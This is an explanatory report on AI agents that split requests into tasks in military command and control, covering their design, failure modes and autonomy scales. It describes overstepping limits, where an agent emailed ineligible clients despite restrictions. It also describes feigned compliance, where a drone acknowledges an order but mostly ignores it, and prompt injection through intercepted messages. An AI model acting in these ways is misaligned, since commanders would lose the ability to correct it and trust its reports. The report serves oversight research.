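# AI systems that break requests into tasks in defence: oversight and accountability

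## How an orchestrating system turns a request into tasks

An orchestrating system is software that takes a request in ordinary language, splits it into smaller tasks, selects data and programs for each one, and returns an answer or acts on it. Armed forces now use or are buying such systems for staff work, cyber operations, planning and targeting support. In June 2026 the US Department of War (the executive branch's name for the Department of Defense) launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*).

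A staff officer who uses an orchestrating system types a question and reads a reply. To produce that reply, the software makes many smaller decisions, such as which database to query and what speed to assume for a tank driving through mud. Human staff used to make these decisions, or engineers made them when they wrote the program.

### Models, tools and agents

A language model is an AI model trained to predict text. Plans, computer code and answers to questions are all text, so a model that predicts text well can write them too. On its own, it can only produce text. Until about 2022, most systems built on language models produced one output for each input and could not query a database or carry a job through several steps. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), a design study for the Brazilian armed forces,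 calls these systems passive.

A tool is anything the system can call on to read data or act, such as a database query, a route calculator or a service that redirects a sensor. Developers give the model a written list of tools that describes what each one does and what inputs it takes. When the model outputs a call to a tool in the agreed format, ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model works from next. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, advises developers in *Building effective agents* to word the list as carefully as the main instructions.

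An agent is a language model joined to tools, a memory and a control loop that repeats that cycle, so that it can take a series of steps towards a goal. An orchestrator is the part of a system that splits a request into subtasks, chooses how each is done and combines the results. It may hand a subtask to another agent, called a subagent. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a design in which subagents are among the orchestrator's tools. At each step, the orchestrator can act on its surroundings directly, call a subagent or finish. It creates each subagent when it is needed by specifying an instruction, some context, a set of tools and a model.

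Usage varies outside these definitions. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that break down tasks between them, while Anthropic applies "agentic" to almost any system in which a language model uses tools.

### An invented example: the river crossing

In an invented example, a staff officer asks which enemy units could reach a river crossing by 06:00 and what to do about them. The orchestrator splits the request into six subtasks, each of which requires choosing a source and a method.

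| Subtask | Choice of source | Choice of method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the area and the units that count | The current operation order, or last week's intelligence summary | A circle around the crossing, or everything within reach by road |
| 2. Fetch positions | The track database, drone imagery, or intercepted radio traffic | Drop old sightings, or project them forward |
| 3. Fetch terrain and weather | A military map or a commercial one; one forecast or another | How to convert rainfall into soft ground |
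| 4. Compute travel times | Handbook speeds, or speeds observed this month | Fastest road route, or likely route at night |
| 5. Rank the threats | Which estimate of each unit's strength | By arrival time, by firepower, or by some mixture |
| 6. Draft options | Which list of available friendly forces | How many options to offer, and what to rule out |

Twelve choices are therefore made before the officer sees anything. With only two options for each, the same question has 2¹², or 4,096, routes to a reply. Many of those routes give the same reply, but some don't. Suppose a tank company is 45 kilometres from the crossing at midnight. At a road speed of 15 kilometres an hour, it arrives at 03:00 and goes on the list. At 6 kilometres an hour, across wet fields, it arrives at 07:30 and is left off. An officer who reads only the finished list can't tell that a speed table determined whether the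 company was included.

### The loop

The orchestrator first has to interpret the request. "Could reach" might mean at best speed or under the conditions forecast for the night, and the system must choose one meaning or ask the user. Some designs allow for asking, such as the supervisor program in Saini and Bishwas (2026), *One Supervisor, Many Modalities*, which stores clarifying questions and the user's replies alongside the request.

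Next comes a plan. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HTN-Orchestrate*, write theirs as a hierarchical task network, a device from older research on automated planning. The network is $T=(V,E_h,E_d)$, where $V$ is the set of tasks, the links $E_h$ join each task to the subtasks it breaks into, and the links $E_d$ record which subtask needs the result of which other. A subtask $v$ can go forward under this condition:

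$$\text{Ready}(v) \iff v \text{ has no children, } v \text{ is pending, and every prerequisite of } v \text{ is completed}$$

In the river-crossing example, the rule lets the system fetch positions and terrain at the same time, but it can't calculate travel times until it has both. A subtask that ended with partial findings also counts as "completed", so the travel-time calculation would start even if the position search had located half the units. The system stores whether each result is resolved or still open, and uses this later when it combines results or considers a new plan.

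Then the orchestrator assigns the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research assistant in which a lead agent writes a brief for each subagent. The engineers found that the brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. So the orchestrator may choose a source itself by naming the track database in its brief, or leave the choice to the subagent by asking only for "current positions".

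Once the subagents have called their tools, the system has to check the results. *SAGE* (2026) gives each subtask a planner, a worker and an evaluator, all language models. The evaluator compares the results with the subtask as the orchestrator worded it. When every subtask has finished, an overall evaluator compares the combined results with the user's original request. If the orchestrator had asked only for tanks when the officer also cared about bridging equipment, only the overall evaluator could catch the omission.

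When results fall short, the system replans. Deng and colleagues' planner can discard the task network, keep the supported findings, and build a new network around them. Limits on the number of rebuilds and on running time stop this from repeating forever. Each parent task waits for all its subtasks and then summarises their results, and this continues up the network until one summary answers the request. If time runs out first, the system writes up what it has and lists the requirements it did not meet. The officer therefore reads a summary of summaries, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs of this kind.

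A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps, tool calls and intermediate results between a request and its outcome. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) uses the word for the orchestrator's decisions and their results. Richard and colleagues, who study how to test such systems, say that testers must now judge the trajectory instead of a single output.

### How a fixed pipeline differs

Software could answer the river-crossing question without an orchestrator. Engineers would write a program that always queries the same track database, loads the same map, applies the same speed table and sorts by arrival time. The program might still use a language model, for example to word the final paragraph. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, which follow a path set by code written beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use as it goes. It recommends the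 simplest design that works, which for a well-defined task is often a workflow.

Fixed pipelines fail on requests that nobody foresaw. Saini and Bishwas, who work at the consultancy PwC, had built an earlier system on hand-written routing rules. When a query matched none of the rules, the system failed and users had to rephrase. They tested its successor, which breaks down queries at run time, against a comparable rule-based system on 2,847 queries. The median time to an accurate answer was 72% lower, and accuracy was about the same. Anthropic reports a larger gain in quality from its multi-agent research assistant, which beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, although multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) as an ordinary chat. Both developers tested their own systems, on civilian tasks. The results explain why buyers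 want the flexibility, but neither shows how easily an outsider could trace how the system reached an answer.

Oversight of the two systems differs because their choices happen at different times. A reviewer can go through a pipeline's twelve choices once, argue with the engineers about the speed table, and know that the settled version holds for every later request. An orchestrator makes the choices afresh for each request and may make them differently each time. Anthropic found that, from identical starting points, one agent might search three sources and another ten.

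A middle course is for a model to generate the plan and the software to freeze it before execution, so that an officer could read all of it. Deng and colleagues deliberately give this up in their design, where a subtask that depends on earlier results receives its internal structure only after those results arrive. The planner can then adapt later work to earlier findings, but an officer who approved the plan at the outset would be approving those subtasks without seeing the steps inside them.

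### The parts of a military system

Richard and colleagues assemble a generic architecture from the technical and policy literature. They offer it as an illustration and make no claim that fielded systems look like this. It has seven components:

- The operator interface carries the officer's intent in and the recommendations out, and lets the officer observe and override.
- The orchestrator runs the control loop, splits the task and delegates.
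- One or more models interpret, reason and select actions.
- Memory and data include the working context of a session, whatever the system keeps from one session or watch to the next, and the collections it searches.
- Tools are the declared capabilities that the system can call, including sensors and other command systems.
- The environment is the operational setting, with its networks and its friendly and hostile actors.
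- Delegated instances are the subagents and further copies of the system that receive subtasks.

Two of these components can change after testing. Memory accumulates, so when the system answers the river-crossing question in March, its memory differs from what it held when it passed its trials in January. The set of tools can also grow beyond the certified configuration.

Braga and colleagues propose a similar layout, with an orchestration core and specialised agents, each with access to a restricted set of tools and data. They add a built-in approval gate, where the system must stop for a person to approve every recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not yet built a prototype.

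### Command, support and the person in the loop

These systems are part of command and control, which is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over forces, together with the people, procedures and systems that support it. Many are fielded as decision support. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines decision-support systems as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. The river-crossing system fits that definition because the officer formally decides. But if its tools include a service that redirects drones, the second subtask could send a drone to look at a road before anyone has made a decision.

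Even reading data affects authority. Command theorists describe any arrangement of command by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent that selects its own sources acquires decision rights, because its selection determines what information the commander has to reason with. They add that this shift often happens without the organisation explicitly deciding to allow it. For example, a headquarters may have bought a system that chooses between drone imagery and radio intercepts without ever issuing an order that software may make that choice.

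The usual terms for human involvement describe where a system stops. A system with a human in the loop cannot continue past a given point until a person approves. A system with a human on the loop continues unless the person supervising it stops it. A partly autonomous system stops at one or more points for a person to decide, and a fully autonomous system runs from request to outcome without waiting for anyone, even if someone is watching.

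The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" come largely from the debate on weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without further input, even though an operator can override them. The arrangement depends on policy as well as engineering, since a drone able to complete a mission under supervision may still be under orders to wait for a person's consent.

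Little of this vocabulary is binding for a planning assistant. The American definitions come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive that covers only weapon systems. Even for weapons, US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though people often attribute that rule to the directive. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

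Suppose the river-crossing system stops after the sixth subtask and waits for the officer to pick an option. It has a human in the loop and is partly autonomous, yet nobody has looked at any of the twelve choices. A gate after the first subtask would let the officer correct the area and the list of units before the remaining subtasks ran. Gates at all twelve choices would bring back most of the staff work that the system was bought to save. Which of these choices must a person make, which must a person approve, and which must a person at least be able to reconstruct afterwards?

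## What can go wrong when the system chooses the tools, data and subtasks

An orchestrating system usually returns an answer even when it has gone wrong. The officer in the river-crossing example gets a tidy list of enemy units and a few options even if the system misinterpreted the question, queried the wrong database or created the wrong subtasks.

Two papers from 2026 catalogue the ways this can happen in military use. Richard and colleagues identify seven properties that make agents hard to test, and illustrate the consequences with invented command scenarios. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, describes six ways a commander can lose control of an agent and works through an imagined mission. Both papers are conceptual, and neither tested a fielded military system. Richard and colleagues inferred most of the problems from the seven properties, and they worked from public documents,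 so classified programmes may already have dealt with some of these problems. The experiments that measured these failures all used civilian or simulated tasks.

The seven properties look like this at the river crossing:

| Property | At the river crossing |
|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Last week's conclusions are still in the system when a new officer takes over the watch |
| Objective flexibility | The system can start to rank threats by a different standard as the night goes on |
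| Expanding integration | A map service that joined in May is available, though the January trials never covered it |
| Open-ended action space | The system can put together actions that nobody listed in advance |
| Proactive information seeking | The system picks which sensors and databases to consult |
| Accumulated non-determinism | Small variations at each step add up, so the same question can produce different lists |
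| Multi-agent coordination and delegation | Subagents pass their results along in ordinary sentences |

### Misreading the request

The officer doesn't say what the headquarters plans to do at the crossing. The officer wants to know which units to block if the plan is to hold it, or which to avoid if the plan is to withdraw across it. If the system assumes the wrong plan, every later step will be based on that assumption. The arrival times may be correct and the options sensible, but they won't fit what the headquarters intends to do. An evaluator that compares each result with its subtask won't detect the mistake, because the subtasks are based on the same assumption.

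An agent uses its own reasoning to interpret an ambiguous order, and each further step can put the order in a new context. Sahoo calls this interpretive divergence. An enemy who plants false intelligence or spoofs a sensor can influence how the agent interprets a genuine order, to the enemy's advantage.

Orders are also incomplete, because people leave out what their colleagues already know. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, measured what happens when nobody writes the limits down. He simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 415 invented contact records and gave an agent the job of emailing quarterly updates. In one version of the instructions, he limited recipients to existing clients who were classed as professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the other, he wrote only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. A simulated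 manager then sent six messages pressing for more recipients, none of which lifted a restriction.

The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when the limits were written down, according to the paper's results table (the abstract gives 2), and in 13 of 15 when they were not. In the worst run it contacted 220 people, although only 14 were eligible. The agent also searched beyond the eligible group in all 30 runs, so a reviewer who checked only the sent emails would have missed much of what it did.

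This is a preprint by a single author, and most of its runs used one model, so the exact rates won't apply to a headquarters. The gap between the two conditions is still large. Everyone on the staff may know not to rely on a certain allied radar feed, but the system can still use it if nobody has added that restriction to the system.

### Choosing the wrong source or tool

In one of Richard and colleagues' vignettes, a system maintains a shared picture of the sea for a naval task group. It estimates where the picture has gaps and queries ships, aircraft and acoustic sensors to fill them. The completeness of the picture therefore depends partly on the system's own estimate of where the gaps are.

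A system tracking land forces may rely on a source that is out of date or incomplete. Suppose the track database was last updated at 22:00, and a tank company left an orchard an hour later. The database still returns a complete record, so nothing prompts the system to check drone imagery, which would have shown that the orchard was empty. The officer sees a unit, a grid reference and an arrival time correctly calculated from the old position. An incomplete source is even harder to notice, because a unit that appears in none of the sources consulted is left off the list without a blank line to mark the gap.

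Tools raise a similar problem, because a model chooses them largely by reading their descriptions. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested whether sales language changes the choice. It compared pairs of tool listings that differed in one respect, such as added praise or a checkable specification. Heavy praise raised a tool's selection rate by about 43 percentage points in both models tested this way. One model's selection rate for a tool whose numerical limit was too small for the job rose from 16% to 51%. When the listings were identical, the first tool's selection rate was about 72 points higher, though Claude favoured the second. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) had already found that some edits to a tool's description alone could make models use it up to ten times as often.

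A defence ministry can vet its tool list more strictly than a public directory does. But contractors will probably still write many of the descriptions, and one tool has to be listed first, so both wording and order could still affect which tool the system chooses.

Systems also choose tools less accurately from a long list. *HumanMCP* (2026) gave three small models 500 queries at each of three list lengths. Their success at finding the right tool fell by about ten percentage points when the list grew from 10 tools to 100; Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) also found that accuracy fell sharply as the number of tools grew, although the tasks with more tools were harder to begin with. These results come from older models. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test on working tool servers, the top three models passed between 78.2% and 82.2% of tasks. Nearly two thirds of the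 diagnosed failures across all models were cognitive rather than faults in calling tools, so a system can make every call in the correct format and still fail the task.

### Retrieved text that acts as an instruction

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material that an agent will read, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. At the river crossing, the material might be an intercepted message, a captured document or a web page about road conditions.

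An injected instruction can change what the system does with accurate information, whereas ordinary deception, such as a decoy tank, gives it false information. For example, the system might find a tank company and calculate its arrival time correctly, but leave it off the list of units because of a sentence in an intercepted message. The officer would then see eleven units instead of twelve. Richard and colleagues point out that conventional input checks don't establish that retrieved text is safe. A message can have the right format, type and range of values and still contain words that redirect the model.

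Developers try to train models to rank instructions by source, so that an operator's standing orders outrank anything that arrives later. This works better in some models than in others. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave models standing instructions to maximise profit, then sent a user message telling them to minimise emissions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 kept to the standing instruction in all ten runs, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the later message. The test provides little direct evidence about hostile text, because a user has a better claim to obedience than an intercepted document does, but it shows that models of the same generation differed in which instruction they prioritised.

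### Missing subtasks and clashing results

None of the six subtasks in the river-crossing example checks whether friendly engineers plan to blow up the bridge at 05:00. If they do, most of the answer is irrelevant, even though all six subtasks finished and passed their checks. Unlike a failed subtask, one that the orchestrator never created produces no error, and an evaluator that has only the officer's request to compare with the answer may have no reason to check the engineers' plans.

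Subagents can also return results that are each sound but don't fit together. Richard and colleagues imagine a planning system that assigns supply, strike and intelligence collection to three subagents. Each produces a workable plan, but the plans assume different timelines and different positions for the same forces. Testing each subagent separately would not reveal the defect, because it appears only when the orchestrator combines their work. Staff officers used to combine such plans themselves, and Richard and colleagues note that the checking they did in conversation is lost when the system takes over this work.

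One subagent might assume that the tank company leaves at midnight and, at road speed, reaches the crossing at 03:00. Another has detected a fuel convoy, assumes the tanks will refuel until 02:00, and plans a blocking position that will be ready at 04:30. Both assumptions are reasonable, but if the tanks do leave at midnight, the blocking force will be in place an hour and a half after they reach the crossing. If the final summary gives the option but leaves out the assumptions, the officer can't compare them.

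An error can also appear more certain as agents pass it on. One subagent might write that the tanks are "probably refuelling", the next that they are refuelling, and the orchestrator might then report a departure time. Richard and colleagues cite research suggesting that whether such an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. Sahoo describes a more extreme version, called cascade severance, in groups of agents that monitor one another. One compromised agent behaves oddly, and its neighbours respond defensively by becoming harder to correct. This makes them look abnormal too, which triggers further defensive responses until the commander has lost control of the group, even though each agent's response may be reasonable in isolation.

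Small error rates add up even when nothing this dramatic happens. Suppose each of the twelve choices from the river-crossing example is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent. The chance that all twelve are right is

$$0.98^{12} \approx 0.78$$

so more than one answer in five contains at least one wrong choice. Real agents don't follow this formula closely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, discusses an experiment in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. Good average results therefore coexisted with occasional total failures, and the survey reports no clear link between the collapses and the model's working memory filling up.

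Variation between runs also makes it harder to tell whether a new design is an improvement. According to research that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation from one run to the next.

### Memory that turns inferences into facts

On Monday the system detects fuel trucks near a village, infers that the tank company is there, and stores that conclusion. On Thursday a new officer takes over and asks about the river crossing. The system gives the village as the company's position, although nobody has seen a tank there.

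Richard and colleagues describe this failure in the naval system, whose memory carries over inferences and observations to the next watch without labelling which is which. The incoming officer gets a fuller picture than a handover briefing would give, but can't tell how much of it to trust. The software version also stays the same, so the retesting that a version change would usually trigger doesn't happen.

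Stored information can affect how a system uses its tools as well as what it reports. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's personal habits and then set them unrelated professional tasks. In one example, the user liked to skim novels and the task was to merge a large product catalogue. That memory could lead the agent to run a "quick" validation before the merge instead of the "comprehensive" one a cautious agent would run.

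The researchers built 105 such scenarios and ran eight models on them. For each scenario they listed the settings that mattered, $P^*$, and counted the ones that changed to a worse value compared with a run without memories, $D_c$. They did this with biased memories ($b$) and with neutral ones ($n$):

$$r_c = \frac{|D_c|}{|P^*|}, \qquad \Delta = r_b - r_n$$

$\Delta$ is the damage caused by the content of the memories, beyond the damage caused by having any memories at all. Neutral memories worsened 5% to 12% of the important settings, depending on the model, while biased memories worsened 38% to 83%. One group of memories described people who valued self-reliance, and the settings at risk included whether the tool would wait for approval before acting.

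The team refined its scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so the figures measure susceptibility, not how often drift happens in ordinary use. The experiment did not test whether memories change which tool an agent selects, but it does suggest how the problem could spread. Common memory software often removes the context when it stores a preference, so "skims novels for fun" can become a general instruction to be quick. The researchers also scanned 6,062 publicly available tools and flagged 608 with settings that looked vulnerable. They tried to induce drift in 50 of the flagged tools and 50 of the others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others.

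An officer who notices a bad memory can tell the system to disregard it, but Sahoo identifies three ways the correction may fail. In state divergence, the officer's idea of what the agent is doing is so outdated that the correction no longer makes sense in the agent's situation. In belief resistance, the agent's accumulated evidence outweighs the officer's instruction. In correction absorption, the agent accepts the instruction but replans in a way that leaves its behaviour largely unchanged.

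In Sahoo's imagined mission, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. Twenty-three minutes in, an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and three of the drones accept it. The commander tells them to disregard the target. Two comply, but the third acknowledges the order and moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. A commander who saw only the acknowledgement would wrongly think the third drone had fully complied.

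### Priorities that change without an order

Suppose a system ranks enemy units by arrival time at midnight but by firepower at 03:00. A new intelligence report may have made heavy units more important, in which case this is the sort of adjustment the headquarters wanted, or the system may have misinterpreted what the commander is trying to protect. Richard and colleagues stress that the two cases look the same from outside. When the system serves several levels of command, the new ranking also changes the tasks of the units below, so it is unclear whether those tasks are right either.

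Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it by having four models manage a simulated share portfolio. The assigned goal was profit in some runs and low emissions in others. The models then received news stories and emails that encouraged them to pursue the opposite goal but never ordered them to switch. The drift score was the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in a run without these messages, minus the share in the test run. An agent whose share fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

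When the instructions simply stated a profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them to pursue only that goal reduced the drift significantly. The agents had more difficulty when goals changed partway through. In another set of runs, they had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to the original one, and they drifted more the longer the temporary phase lasted. They drifted more by omission than by action, often buying the right shares again but failing to sell the wrong ones. The researchers suspect that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier actions, though they call the evidence suggestive.

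Suppose an officer tells the system to concentrate on the northern road until 02:00 and then return to the whole area. At 02:30 it answers questions about the south correctly, but it hasn't resumed its regular checks there. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that goal drift emerges gradually from locally plausible actions. No single step therefore has to look wrong.

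Voroshilov's agent shows how the available data can influence which restriction an agent drops. With one set of contact records, it dropped the restriction on investor classification and kept the one on consent. With another set, where ignoring classification would have added only eleven names, it dropped the consent restriction in all fifteen runs. The legal seriousness of each restriction did not affect which one it dropped. The same software, given the same instructions, could therefore relax different rules at two headquarters because their databases differ.

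### Harmless pieces, harmful combinations

Suppose the system looks for friendly forces that could defend the crossing. It finds a fuel delivery in a logistics database, cancelled leave in a personnel file, a booking for bridging equipment and a request for a 04:00 weather forecast. Each item has a low classification, but a paragraph that combines them reveals where and when a brigade intends to cross the river.

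Security officers have long known that a compilation of records can need a higher classification than any single record in it. An orchestrator compiles records constantly, and may do so without anyone having decided to combine them. If the software checks permissions one query at a time, every query passes. The reply looks like a well-sourced staff summary, but it may carry only the marking of its most sensitive source, which is too low for what the combined records disclose. Coalition operations make this harder. In Richard and colleagues' scenario, each nation's system follows its own classification rules while a shared orchestrator merges their results.

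Sahoo's remaining failure, commitment irreversibility, occurs when small tool calls, each authorised, add up to something that nobody can reverse. The river-crossing system, for example, might be allowed to redirect drones, send warning orders and reserve fuel. It sends a drone along the northern road, warns the reserve company to prepare, and assigns that company the fuel another unit was counting on. By 03:00 the enemy has seen the drone and knows which road interests the headquarters, and the other unit doesn't have the fuel to move. The officer still hasn't chosen an option, and the log contains three routine entries, all within the system's permissions.

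An action's type is a poor guide to its importance. Richard and colleagues compare two reassignments that a force-allocation system might propose. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other moves the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. The software classes both as unit reassignments, so a tester who sampled one example from that category might well pick the maintenance unit.

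### Which failures better models would reduce

The clearest evidence of improvement is on goal drift. Menon and colleagues repeated the share-trading test with newer models, and over 30 steps only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted more than slightly. But this improvement did not always hold when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Most models recovered better in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends on the task. Even newer models have since replaced several of those in the study, but an orchestrator that uses cheap models for routine subtasks and a stronger one for the final answer recreates this kind of handover.

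Better training should also improve tool choice, the splitting of requests and the handling of irrelevant memories, though progress on memories isn't automatic. On Dabas and colleagues' scenarios, the excess damage $\Delta$ for two 2026 models was 0.43 (GPT-5.4) and 0.74 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still well above the 7% with neutral memories. The researchers suspect that developers reward models for personalising answers and rarely penalise them for doing so in the wrong place. If so, changing what developers reward could help.

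Better models can only partly solve prompt injection. They can learn to recognise more hostile text, but as long as orders and evidence reach a model through the same channel, it has to judge which is which, and an enemy can keep trying to pass off text as an order.

Other failures come from outside the model. No model can account for the officer's plan to withdraw if neither the request nor the files mention it. A stronger model might detect that the track database is four hours old and request imagery, but it can't report a tank that no available sensor has seen. An inference can be told apart from an observation later only if the memory software records which is which, and an orchestrator can reconcile its subagents' assumptions only if the subagents report them. Greater capability could even make disclosure by combination worse, since a model that draws better conclusions from scattered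 records will reveal more when it writes them down. A better model also can't undo the enemy's sighting of a drone.

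## How autonomy has been graded, from early automation to AI agents

Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to put a number on how much of a job a machine does without a person. Armed forces could write such a number into a contract, a test plan or an order that limits what a system may do by itself. The earliest scales described remotely operated machines and later ones describe software agents, but the scales differ in what the number is meant to measure.

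### Ten levels, from undersea vehicles

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people remotely control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles. They graded the ways of dividing work between operator and computer on a ten-level scale. The table shows the scale roughly as later authors reproduce it, applied to a warning order for a blocking force at the river crossing.

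| Level | What the computer does | At the river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer works from a map |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists every possible blocking position |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends the northern road |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if a person approves | It sends the order once the officer agrees |
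| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts | It sends the order in ten minutes unless the officer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | It sends the order and reports that it has |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | The officer has to ask whether an order went out |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | It reports the orders it rates as important |
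| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It sends orders whatever the officer wants |

A human in the loop matches level 5 and a human on the loop matches level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports after it has acted. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, summarises a shorter scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995) that also separates in the loop from on the loop. The first is "consensual AI", in which the system decides and a person has to concur. The second is "monitored AI", in which the system decides and acts, and a person can only veto.

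These scales work well for a single decision. But the river-crossing system makes twelve choices before it offers the officer anything, and a rating of 3 or 5 for the final step does not cover those choices.

### Separate grades for four functions

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. It grades the automation of each function separately, from low to high. A radar that tracks aircraft automatically and leaves everything else to its crew would rate high on the first function and low on the other three.

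They wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can require new coordination from the operator. For example, an officer who no longer plots enemy positions may now have to find out which database the plot came from.

A profile of four grades shows how designers divided the work, but it may be a poor guide to what operators do. Replying to comments by another researcher, Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. How people and automation interact probably depends on more than how people process information. For example, officers at two headquarters could use the same software with the same four grades, but those at one might check its sources every night while those at the other never did.

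### Why a Pentagon panel rejected levels

By 2012 the American armed services had several competing scales of autonomy. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* notes that different writers' levels of autonomy rarely agreed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had found that the services, and even groups within one service, were spending heavily on definitions, and it concluded that this was counterproductive. A board briefing worded its recommendation as "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

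The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) traces many of the scales to a misreading of Sheridan. He meant his levels to describe how a person and a machine were dividing the work at a given moment. Planners used them to measure technical progress, assigning each vehicle a single level and treating each level as harder to build than the one below it. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

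The panel also objected that no mission stays at one level. A drone flies, watches, plans and reports at the same time, and the division of work between people and the computer can differ for each function and change from minute to minute. Engineers who aimed for the next level so concentrated on what the computer could do alone that they neglected tools to show a commander what it was doing. The services then had to fill the gaps with extra people. The panel wanted commanders to accept that there are "no fully autonomous systems", just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers, because people supervise every system to some degree.

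It proposed that designers look at each system from three viewpoints. One is the user's place in the chain of command, since a pilot, a team leader and a mission commander need different help. Another is the mission's timeline, from preparation through execution to completion. The last is a set of five trade-offs that can go wrong when a system gains a new capability:

- performance in expected conditions against resilience to surprises
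- efficiency in following a plan against noticing that the plan no longer holds
- central control against distributed control
- the local view against the wider view
- short-term goals against long-term ones

The panel illustrated the first trade-off with surveillance drones. The services had expected to keep about 20 patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 around the clock, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol.

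The objection to a single level applies even more strongly to an orchestrator, which can divide the work differently for each request. The panel also said that designers fix a vehicle's independence, because its information, computing time and algorithms limit what it can do. An orchestrator's designers no longer fix all of those limits, because its memory and tools can change after delivery. The proposed framework also produces a list of design questions, which is harder to put in a contract than a grade. That may be one reason why researchers on AI agents went back to levels.

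### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the AI-agent scale that other authors in this section use most. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's role.

| Level and role | Who plans | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | Call on the agent for each piece of work, and accept or ignore its suggestions |
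| 2. Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan and the results, divide up the tasks, take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, after asking for advice | Pause the agent, comment, ask for changes; there may be no way to edit or take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent, which displays its plan | Say in advance which actions need approval, approve or reject them, supply passwords |
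| 5. Observer | The agent | Read the activity log, or switch everything off |

They illustrate all five levels with a single request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. At level 1, the user searches for reports and the agent summarises them on demand. At level 2, the user might hand the reading to the agent but keep the data analysis. A level 3 agent plans the research, asks which areas to explore further, and might ask what the user wants from the report before writing it. A level 4 agent chooses the areas itself and stops only when it hits an obstacle or needs consent. Before writing up, it proposes a bullet-pointed document and waits for a yes or no. At level 5, the user just receives the finished report.

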